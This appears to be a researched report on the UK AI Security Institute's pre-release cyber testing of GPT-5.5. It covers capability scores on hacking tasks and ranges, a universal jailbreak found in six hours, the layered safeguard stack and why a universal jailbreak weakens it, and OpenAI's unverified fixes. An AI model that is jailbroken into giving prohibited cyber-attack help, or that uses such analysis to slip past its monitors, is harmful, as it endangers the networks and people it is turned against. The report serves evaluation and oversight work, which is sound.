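# The UK AI Security Institute's testing of GPT-5.5 before its release

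## What the institute was given to test, and on what terms

In spring 2026, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, access to GPT-5.5 before its release. AISI measured how well the model could carry out cyber attacks and tried to bypass the safeguards against misuse of that ability. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, disclosed the jailbreak and stated that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration, meaning the model and safeguard settings used in the release.

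### The institute, the model and the reasons for testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and conducts and funds research into remedies. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's description of its role does not include a regulator's power to license a model or forbid its release.

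A minister told the UK Parliament that the AI Security Institute focuses on AI risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute tracks how fast models improve at cyber tasks so that governments can prepare, and it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

OpenAI built GPT-5.5 to work on a computer for long stretches, writing code, researching online, producing documents, and moving between software tools until a job is finished. Much of that skill is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, because testing a network for weaknesses uses the same techniques as breaking into it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. It had also treated the earlier models GPT-5.3-Codex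 and GPT-5.4 Thinking as High, but it considered GPT-5.5 more capable and widened the safeguards accordingly.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company works with partner governments before launch because they bring national security expertise, outsiders spot problems its own staff might miss, and the work builds trust and helps adoption. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, makes the narrower point that in highly specialised or classified areas a developer may not have the data or the people to run the test itself.

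One example of the benefit came in July 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which was quick enough that security did not conflict with its commercial interests.

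### Capability tests and safeguard tests

AISI ran two kinds of tests on GPT-5.5, which require different things from the developer. Capability tests measure what the model can do with few restrictions, while safeguard tests check whether someone intent on misuse could get access to those capabilities through the product.

Refusals are the main problem in a capability test. If a model refuses to attack a practice server, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the model may have been able to do it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, had this problem. It worked with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, but on one benchmark the model itself refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-refusal checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at one point in its development and made less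 likely to refuse.

In a safeguard test, the testers try to get past the model's refusals, the automated monitors that block answers, the enforcement against suspicious accounts and the limits on who can use the riskier functions. OpenAI calls these layers the safeguard stack. The testers attack it with jailbreaks, which OpenAI defines as adversarial or unusual prompts designed to get round a model's safety guardrails and elicit harmful help. A jailbreak that works once may be luck, but a universal jailbreak works across a whole range of prohibited requests. The attacker does not have to start again with each question, which matters in an intrusion that takes many steps.

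The exact settings also matter more when testing safeguards than when testing capability. A month after the release, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separated claims about capability from claims about safeguards, and recommended that testers of safeguards report which configuration they had tested. If a developer retrains a monitor or changes what it blocks, earlier safeguard results describe a version no longer in use. Earlier capability results may still hold, because the model itself may not have changed.

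Each test is of little use without the other. A jailbreak would hardly matter if the model were bad at hacking, and a model that is good at hacking is less dangerous than its scores suggest if its safeguards hold. The jailbreak of GPT-5.5 matters because the model scored at or near the top of those AISI had tested on cyber tasks.

### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI gave AISI two versions of the model for the capability tests. One was a "representative launch checkpoint", and the other refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI also supplied a set of malicious cyber queries for the safeguard test.

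OpenAI does not explain in the card how close AISI's "representative" launch checkpoint was to the model released on 23 April. It does say that the versions SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to run its evaluations again. "Reduced refusals" also does not mean that the model never refused. OpenAI has elsewhere given testers "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer any request however harmful, but it does not use that term for the version it gave AISI. Some refusals may have remained and lowered the scores a little. The playbook recommends that evaluators report how many samples refusals spoiled, but the card gives no such count for AISI's tests.

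OpenAI wrote the policy on what GPT-5.5 must not do and also provided the queries AISI used to test it, which the card mentions in a single clause. A shared list settles in advance what counts as a violation, so tester and developer do not end up arguing about whether a given answer was really harmful. But the list also limits the result, because AISI's jailbreak was shown to be universal only across those queries, and the card omits their number and contents. Since the jailbreak worked on every query, this limit does little to weaken the finding that the safeguards failed on requests OpenAI had picked. The limit would have mattered more if the jailbreak had failed, because safeguards that hold against a developer's own list are weak evidence of how they would handle requests the developer did not think of. In the biological safeguard tests on the same model, OpenAI supplied some of the prompts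 and marking schemes, while other testing used schemes that experts had developed and mapped to OpenAI's risk categories.

CAISI received the same pair of checkpoints and used them for biology as well as cyber. Its cyber experts worked mainly with launch versions of the model and switched to the reduced-refusal version when the model refused a request. OpenAI does not report any CAISI test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The table compares the access both bodies had to GPT-5.5 with the access AISI had in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

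| | AISI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, biological safeguards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyber | Cyber and biology | Biology |
| Versions of the model | Representative launch checkpoint; reduced-refusal checkpoint | Representative launch checkpoint; reduced-refusal checkpoints | "Helpful-only" variants, among others |
| Safeguard test | Yes, on queries from OpenAI | None reported | Yes, in repeated rounds from May to August |
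| Inside view of the safeguards | None reported | None reported | Unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance, the monitors' reasoning, some protections switched off |

The 2025 access was much deeper than any OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5. AISI could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitoring models, meaning the written reasoning they used to judge a conversation, and OpenAI turned off its account-banning system so that the testers could keep going. The two teams met about once a week and went through more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI may have left such details out of the GPT-5.5 card, which has only one short paragraph on the safeguard test, so AISI did not necessarily have less to work with in 2026.

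### The agreements behind the access

The document that looks most like a legal basis is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, signed it in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Most of it concerns economic growth, including using OpenAI's models in public services, building data infrastructure and helping small businesses. Security takes up one section of two sentences. In the first, OpenAI and the government undertake to work together to understand AI's capabilities and security risks and to mitigate those risks. The second lists what this "may include", among them an expanded partnership between OpenAI and AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information.

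That is a statement of intent, and the memorandum contains no promise of access to unreleased models, no notice period before a launch, and no procedure for the case where AISI finds something alarming. DSIT and OpenAI agreed that the memorandum was voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements. A firmer contract could therefore exist alongside it, but the memorandum does not identify one.

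AISI had access to OpenAI's models before the memorandum, which refers to an "existing partnership". *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a joint British and American test of a model that OpenAI released in December 2024. When the American institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, NIST said the institute would give both companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with its British partner.

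OpenAI's September 2025 account of this work mentions "voluntary agreements" with both institutes but doesn't give their terms. It describes what the parties had done up to then, and OpenAI makes no commitment in it about later models. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute calls its work with OpenAI and Anthropic "ongoing voluntary collaborations", meant to help governments better understand AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems.

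The American arrangement is somewhat better documented, but only in sources published after the release. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow government testing before release, including in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. Neither source shows which version of the memoranda was in force when CAISI tested GPT-5.5. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to change under the American arrangement too.

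None of these documents gives AISI the power to delay a release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged that GPT-5.5's safeguards were good enough, working from an internal version of the company's safeguards report. AISI could tell OpenAI what it had found, and OpenAI made several changes after hearing of the jailbreak, but OpenAI had the final say on whether those changes were enough and when to launch.

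### The dates, and the gaps between them

OpenAI published the system card on 23 April 2026, the day it released GPT-5.5. The next day it added information about safeguards for the API, through which other companies build the model into their own software. One addition is about an identifier that lets OpenAI trace abuse to a single end user of a customer's product. OpenAI did not change the paragraph on AISI's safeguard test. AISI's own evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities was public by 30 April, when Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog and remarked that GPT-5.5, unlike Anthropic's comparable Claude Mythos, was already generally available.

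It is unclear whether AISI needed OpenAI's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements and submit anything they want to publish for OpenAI's written approval. But it mentions OpenAI's work with AISI and CAISI separately, among other forms of outside input, and the contract extracts it prints are from agreements with suppliers, which may or may not resemble what a government body signed. The system card, the memorandum and OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with AISI contain no publication terms for AISI.

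The card also gives no dates for AISI's testing, although it places SecureBio's between 2 and 9 April. AISI may have been testing in the same weeks, but the card does not confirm this. AISI put six hours of work into the jailbreak, which it could have done at any point in a test window of unknown length. OpenAI does not say when AISI reported the jailbreak either, so a reader cannot work out how long OpenAI had to repair the safeguards, or how much time remained before 23 April to send AISI a working version to test again.

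## How well GPT-5.5 carried out cyber attacks in the tests

AISI measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability with two kinds of test. Short, self-contained problems tested one skill at a time, and simulated networks tested whether the model could carry out a complete attack involving dozens of steps. GPT-5.5's exact scores are unsettled because three sets of figures that appeared within about three weeks don't match.

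### The narrow tasks and the cyber ranges

The short problems are capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. AISI's suite has 95 of these tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). AISI built the advanced tasks with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In one of the harder tasks, the model had to build its own tool for decoding a compiled program. GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds at a cost of $1.73, according to an Ars Technica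 report that appears in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

The simulated networks are cyber ranges. Experts build them from hosts, services and vulnerabilities and arrange these in a chain, which begins, as the AI Security Institute explains, at the point where the attacker first has access to the network. AISI had two ranges in spring 2026:

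- "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps. The model starts without any login credentials and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.
- "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, and the attack takes seven steps.

AISI counts how many attempts reach the end of a range, and for The Last Ones it also publishes the average number of steps completed.

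AISI capped each attempt at a narrow task at 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and each attempt at a range at 100 million. Performance was still rising at both limits, so the scores understate what GPT-5.5 could do with more tokens. AISI researchers found the same pattern in earlier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used seven benchmarks, including AISI's narrow tasks and The Last Ones. They concluded that a score at one fixed token budget can increasingly understate the capability of newer models, which make better use of extra tokens, and they recommend reporting capability as a curve across token budgets. OpenAI reported single scores for GPT-5.5 and noted that higher limits would improve them.

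### The expert tasks

OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.5 solved all of AISI's lower-difficulty tasks, so only the expert tier still separates it from other strong models. On expert tasks, it scored 66.7% ± 15.9% at pass@1 and 90.5% ± 12.9% at pass@5, compared with 52.4% ± 19.2% and 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4. Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 measures reliability on a single try, while pass@5 better reflects the position of an attacker who can try again.

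The margins of error are wide because the expert tier has few tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the number, but the figures fit a set of 21, since 19 out of 21 is 90.5%, 15 out of 21 is 71.4%, and the usual 95% margins for those proportions are 12.9 and 19.8 points. If there were 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved four more than GPT-5.4 at pass@5. At pass@1 the two models' ranges overlap, at about 51% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and 33% to 72% for GPT-5.4. The overlap alone doesn't show that the models are equal. Both faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but OpenAI did not publish one.

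AISI's publication of 30 April, a week after the release, put GPT-5.5's average on expert tasks at 71.4%, up from 66.7%, according to Digital Watch and The Decoder. GPT-5.4's pass@5 score also happens to be 71.4%, but the press figure for GPT-5.4 was still 52.4%, which matches its pass@1 score in the system card. AISI had therefore probably not changed how it calculated the average, and the difference came from GPT-5.5's own attempts or from the version AISI tested. None of the reports explains it. With 21 tasks and five attempts at each, five more successes out of 105 would account for the increase.

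The suite is also running out of difficult tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, looked at the six tasks that the institute thinks would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI can still use tasks like these to confirm that a model is very capable, but not to find the limits of its ability.

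### One network, three different counts

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 1 of 10 attempts, according to OpenAI's system card of 23 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), The Decoder and Digital Watch gave AISI's 30 April figure as 2 of 10. In May, AISI reported 3 of 10. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never completed the range.

AISI did not say why the count rose. It may have run new attempts or tested a later version of the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives the model's name as "GPT-5.5-Cyber" in the caption to AISI's chart, so the May figure may be for that variant, which is meant for security work. OpenAI says it trained the variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. It could still finish more often because it refuses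 less. But AISI's own text refers only to "GPT-5.5", so it is unclear which model produced the May figure.

Chance alone could explain all three numbers. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 20%, ten attempts would give exactly one success 27% of the time, two 30% of the time and three 20% of the time.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. For 1 success in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, one or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, one or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval is about 3% to 56% for 2 successes in 10, and about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10. These results are too imprecise to rank two models or to show that GPT-5.5 improved between April and May. They do show that the model can complete the whole chain without help,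 since a single success is enough to establish that.

### Claude Mythos Preview on the same tests

The obvious model to compare with GPT-5.5 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available to only about 40 organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos had a 73% success rate on expert tasks. Mythos was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By 30 April, press reports gave AISI's expert-task figure for Mythos as 68.6%, another unexplained change.

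| | System card, 23 April | Press reports of AISI's 30 April figures | AISI, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, expert tasks (average) | 66.7% | 71.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, Cooling Tower | Unsolved | Unsolved | No success reported |
| Mythos Preview, expert tasks (average) | – | 68.6% | – |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | – | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
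| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | – | Unsolved | 3 of 10 (newer version) |

The Ars Technica report on Slashdot gives GPT-5.5 three successes on The Last Ones and Mythos two. Ars Technica probably swapped the counts, because AISI's own April account of Mythos gives it three, and Axios and The Decoder agree.

In the system card, GPT-5.5 has the second-highest pass@1 score on expert tasks of any model AISI had tested. In the later figures, it leads Mythos by 2.8 points. Neither ranking means much, because the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about 16 points. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones is a better basis for comparison because it credits partial progress, whereas the completion count treats a run that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 2. Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and The Decoder reported an average of about 22 for GPT-5.5.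 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model when AISI tested Mythos, averaged 16. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos were about equally good.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones is weak evidence that it is the better attacker. If both models had the same true success rate, a gap at least as wide as 6 against 3 would occur about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Cooling Tower is better evidence of a difference, since AISI has reported no success there for GPT-5.5. But that failure is little guide to GPT-5.5's knowledge of industrial equipment. According to The Decoder, it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system, as the earlier version of Mythos had.

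Axios reported that Anthropic had estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to Mythos's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Digital Watch, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models and might be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Two models are a small sample, but it is unlikely that two companies separately reached the same level through methods specific to hacking.

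### From the test network to a real one

Based on the range result, AISI judged that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack small company networks from start to finish on its own if someone has already gained access for it and security is weak, for example with no active defences, little monitoring and a slow response to incidents. AISI's ranges have no defenders watching, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Its success rate on The Last Ones therefore probably overstates how often it would succeed against a well-defended network, although the token limit has the opposite effect. OpenAI's safeguards would also hinder ordinary users attempting such attacks.

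Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, evaluated GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, and its results give some idea of how much the lack of defenders in AISI's ranges matters. GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time in simulated network attacks, 92% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 54% in avoiding detection. AISI's ranges did not penalise the model for doing badly at avoiding detection, its weakest skill. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of longer scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges with an average success rate of 26%, while GPT-5.4 solved 5 with an average of 9%. The cost of each success fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker and could assist even experts, but that weaknesses such as poor operational security would limit it in the real world. Irregular also helped build AISI's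 advanced tasks, so its results are not fully independent confirmation of AISI's.

GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's experts worked with the model directly, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities and in choosing targets. OpenAI gives no scores for either part of CAISI's assessment, so it's hard to say how far it conflicts with the larger gains that AISI and Irregular measured. A model can also score better on benchmarks by persisting through many automated attempts, and an expert may not notice that persistence in a question-and-answer session.

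### Why OpenAI rated the model High and not Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits of every severity without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI's ranges could not show whether GPT-5.5 meets either condition, because their networks are not hardened and have familiar kinds of weaknesses.

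OpenAI's own standard tests also had little room left to measure improvement. GPT-5.5 had saturated the company's professional capture-the-flag set and completed 14 of its 15 range scenarios at least once in 16 tries, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. To rule out Critical, OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP, an internal test in which the model searches for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browser targets. The model can read the source code and pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. A crash counts only as a lead; for more credit, the model must produce a result that others can reproduce and that a separate verifier confirms is a real security problem.

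GPT-5.5 found credible memory-safety flaws in hardened targets and sometimes gained enough control for an attacker to build on. It did not turn any of these flaws into a complete working exploit. OpenAI said the model searched widely enough but failed because it was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into something usable. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model's cyber capability was High but not Critical.

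A negative result like this depends on how hard the tester tried. OpenAI describes the computing budget as high but gives no figure, and it doesn't report that AISI or anyone else repeated the test. The gap between the two levels may also be small, because the model already did much of the work that comes before a finished exploit.

Later results make the rating look about right. AISI has since built a hardened range named Zero Energy, which took five months to prepare, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, failed it every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a similar jump in average CyScenarioBench scores, from 26% for GPT-5.5 and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol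 to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). The Zero Energy evidence is indirect because Help Net Security mentions no run with GPT-5.5, but it would be surprising if GPT-5.5 could break into a hardened network that its successor could not.

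## The jailbreak, OpenAI's changes and the check that was not completed

OpenAI released a model with these skills to the public, so it relied on the safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the dangerous ones.

### The layers of the safeguard stack

The first layer is GPT-5.5 itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised, destructive or harmful actions, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. OpenAI measured how often the model followed the company's cyber policy on two sets of deliberately difficult cases. On cases from real users' conversations, the rate was 0.928, down from 0.964 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On synthetic cases, which cover situations rare in real use, it was 0.975, almost the same as for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

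GPT-5.5 broke the policy in 72 of every 1,000 hard cases from real use, twice the rate of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase or say whether the model was wrongly answering requests or wrongly refusing them. The test cases include legitimate requests, so refusing to help a defender may count as an error. But OpenAI had also adjusted the training to reduce unnecessary refusals, which makes it more likely that the model answered some requests it should have refused. Neither rate describes ordinary traffic, where most requests are much easier to judge.

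Two automated monitors come next. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the classifier passes it to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner matches the answer against a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocking to searching for vulnerabilities at scale with autonomous agents and to chaining exploits together, both of which security professionals also do. The reasoner can't block anything the classifier fails to pass on, which is one weakness of this design.

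Account enforcement is slower. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it. The additions of 24 April describe arrangements with business customers that handle a lot of security work. OpenAI either keeps the content its classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that staff can investigate, or exchanges threat intelligence with the customer.

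Finally, Trusted Access for Cyber loosens the restrictions for people who verify their identity and have a legitimate use for the riskier help. OpenAI also asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, where the safeguards might hinder defenders. The advisers said much authorised vulnerability research should stay open to everyone if it concerns the user's own systems, open-source code or a lab environment. This limits how strict the monitors can be, because tighter blocking also stops some of that research.

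OpenAI published performance figures for only one of these layers, the trained refusals. The card contains no figures for how often the cyber monitors catch what they should or how quickly OpenAI acts against suspicious accounts.

### The attack and the six hours

AISI's jailbreak worked in multi-turn agentic settings too, where the model uses tools and carries a task through many steps.

The agentic result is the more serious one, because OpenAI's case for its safeguards depends on long tasks being hard to jailbreak. OpenAI argues in its later system card for GPT-5.6 that meaningful help with a cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If the attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each one, the model does the task worse and the effort required of the attacker rises steeply. For example, if each turn had a hypothetical 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and a single block ended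 the attempt, a 50-turn attack would succeed about 0.5% of the time.

That calculation treats each turn as independent. But a universal jailbreak that works on one turn will probably work on the next, so the length of the task gives much less protection. AISI found a universal jailbreak, the kind OpenAI says it concentrates on blocking. OpenAI says it worries less about jailbreaks that work only on a single task.

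The attack took six hours to develop. Using a finished jailbreak takes far less time, and anyone who has one can share it. OpenAI doesn't say whether one expert worked for six hours or several people shared the time. Either way, AISI's staff are not typical attackers, since the institute had spent months in 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A novice working alone would probably need much longer, or fail.

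OpenAI also doesn't report which layers were running during the test. AISI obtained prohibited answers, so the trained refusals must have failed, and so must the monitors if they were on. Account enforcement may have been off, as it was for AISI's biological tests in 2025. We therefore can't tell from the finding whether OpenAI would have noticed and banned an ordinary user who spent six hours trying the same thing.

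### The changes and the version AISI received

After AISI found the jailbreak, OpenAI made "several updates to the safeguard stack", but it doesn't say which layers it changed. Retraining the model, rewriting the monitors' policy and lowering the threshold for account reviews would all fit that description, but would protect against different things.

AISI could not confirm that the updates worked. OpenAI attributes this to "a configuration issue in the version provided", presumably an updated version it had sent AISI to check. The news site The Decoder instead wrote of a configuration issue "in the deployed version", and the South Korean outlet Digital Today placed it in the "deployment environment". Both phrases suggest that the public was using a wrongly configured product. OpenAI's sentence is about the version AISI received. It doesn't indicate that the released product had the same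 fault, though it doesn't rule that out.

OpenAI did not explain what the issue was. The version may have lacked some of the updates, or its settings may have differed from the launch settings in some other way. It is also unclear whether AISI ran any tests on it before someone noticed the problem.

A bigger omission is that the card doesn't report whether AISI's original attack still worked, on either the faulty version or the released one. Replaying a known attack is quicker than developing a new one, and OpenAI could have done it without AISI's help. It probably did, since it would be strange to repair a safeguard without trying the attack that had broken it.

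OpenAI also does not say whether it considered delaying the release so that AISI could test a corrected version. AISI's list of blog posts through October 2026 has no title announcing a later retest, and OpenAI's account of AISI's safeguard testing in the GPT-5.6 card covers only that model. AISI may still have retested GPT-5.5 after the release without publishing the result.

### How far the other evidence fills the gap

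Saying that OpenAI fixed the problem could mean three things:

- The safeguards now block the attack that AISI reported.
- A new universal jailbreak would take an expert team much longer than six hours to find.
- Both of these are true of the configuration that users actually get.

Replaying AISI's attack would show whether the safeguards block it. To learn how long a new attack takes to find, experts would have to search for one again and record their hours. Both tests would have to use the released settings or settings shown to be equivalent. There is no single set of released settings, because OpenAI's enforcement varies between its products, it treats trusted users more permissively, and it expected to keep refining its policies after launch.

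The card's best evidence about the final launch configuration, which AISI couldn't check, comes from other outside testers. OpenAI reports that expert red-teamers, whom it doesn't name, also attacked the cyber safeguards, including over longer agentic tasks. In the final configuration, the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from these campaigns.

The result doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, though, unless the other red-teamers happened to find the same one. OpenAI used the campaigns to validate successive changes to the safeguards, so by launch it already knew about the jailbreaks it was counting. Blocking them shows that the repairs worked against known attacks, but is little evidence about new ones. The result also includes only "verified" and "high-severity" jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it started with or how many it left out as unverified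 or less severe.

OpenAI's one broader claim is that later configurations were more robust against jailbreak strategies the red-teamers had already seen. A strategy can cover many prompts, so this is some evidence that the repairs went beyond single examples. OpenAI says the later configurations also improved on "response-blocking issues", which suggests that blocking had not always worked as intended during testing, but it doesn't connect these issues with the fault in AISI's version.

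The card gives more detail about biological misuse. Persistent experts got the model itself to produce prohibited biological content, but the safety reasoner identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI does not say which of these layers failed against AISI's cyber jailbreak.

The approval by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was a judgement, not another test. The group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, a standard they could meet even if some jailbreaks still worked. The internal report the group used may have described AISI's attack and the repair in more detail. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the group gave to the uncompleted check, or whether any member asked for another attempt.

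In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published the day after the release, Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is correct for the final configuration. The other red-teamers came from outside the company, but the public saw their results only through OpenAI's summary. Hashim did not call the model dangerous. He accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts gave extra protection.

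### How much a patch is likely to add

In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the system card in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of OpenAI's changes. He argued that if AISI could break through in six hours, one should assume that a team of the same ability would now need only modestly more time. He thought OpenAI had probably dealt with the easiest attacks and that others remained.

His estimate depends on how many other attacks there are. In a crude model, an expert team needs six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and all such jailbreaks are equally hard to find. If there are ten and OpenAI removes one, the average rises to 6 hours and 40 minutes. If there are only two, it rises to 12 hours. If there is only one, removing it leaves none to find. A repair that blocks a family of related attacks would add more time than one that blocks a single method.

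Nobody has published an estimate of how many jailbreaks remained in GPT-5.5. AISI later found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, which makes Mowshowitz's view more plausible. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how much effort is enough. Without a second timed search, nobody can tell how much effort OpenAI's updates added.

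OpenAI responds that attackers have to get past more than one layer of safeguards. This helps most when the layers fail on different requests. If the model wrongly answers 10% of a set of prohibited requests and the monitors miss 20% of the same set, both layers fail on 2% of the requests when their errors are unrelated, but on up to 10% when the same requests defeat both. For GPT-5.6's biological safeguards, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely. A universal jailbreak that gets past both the model and the monitors removes most of the benefit of having several layers.

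Account enforcement also makes it risky to search for a jailbreak. Someone looking for one will probably fail many times first, and the failed attempts can draw attention to the account. If AISI worked without the threat of a ban, its six hours could understate the effort an outsider would need. Enforcement offers less protection against someone who already has a working jailbreak.

Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable, because making misuse annoying enough stops most people most of the time. But he thinks an attacker who is determined enough will succeed unless the developer cuts off their access as soon as it catches them. On that view, the speed of OpenAI's enforcement matters at least as much as the repair to the jailbreak. OpenAI published only a general description of its enforcement.

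### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI described AISI's safeguard test in four sentences, fewer than 80 words. To its credit, it used them to report facts that reflect badly on the product. AISI might have published these facts anyway, but OpenAI put them in the card on the day of release, when customers and journalists were most likely to read it. Without these facts, the safeguards would have looked much stronger because of their success against the other red-teamers' jailbreaks.

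OpenAI had good reason to leave out a detailed account of the jailbreak, which could help people reproduce it. But it could have given the number of queries, the dates of the test, the layers that were switched on and the general nature of the configuration issue without helping an attacker much. It could also have said, with as little risk, whether AISI's attack still worked at launch and whether the two organisations had agreed on a retest.

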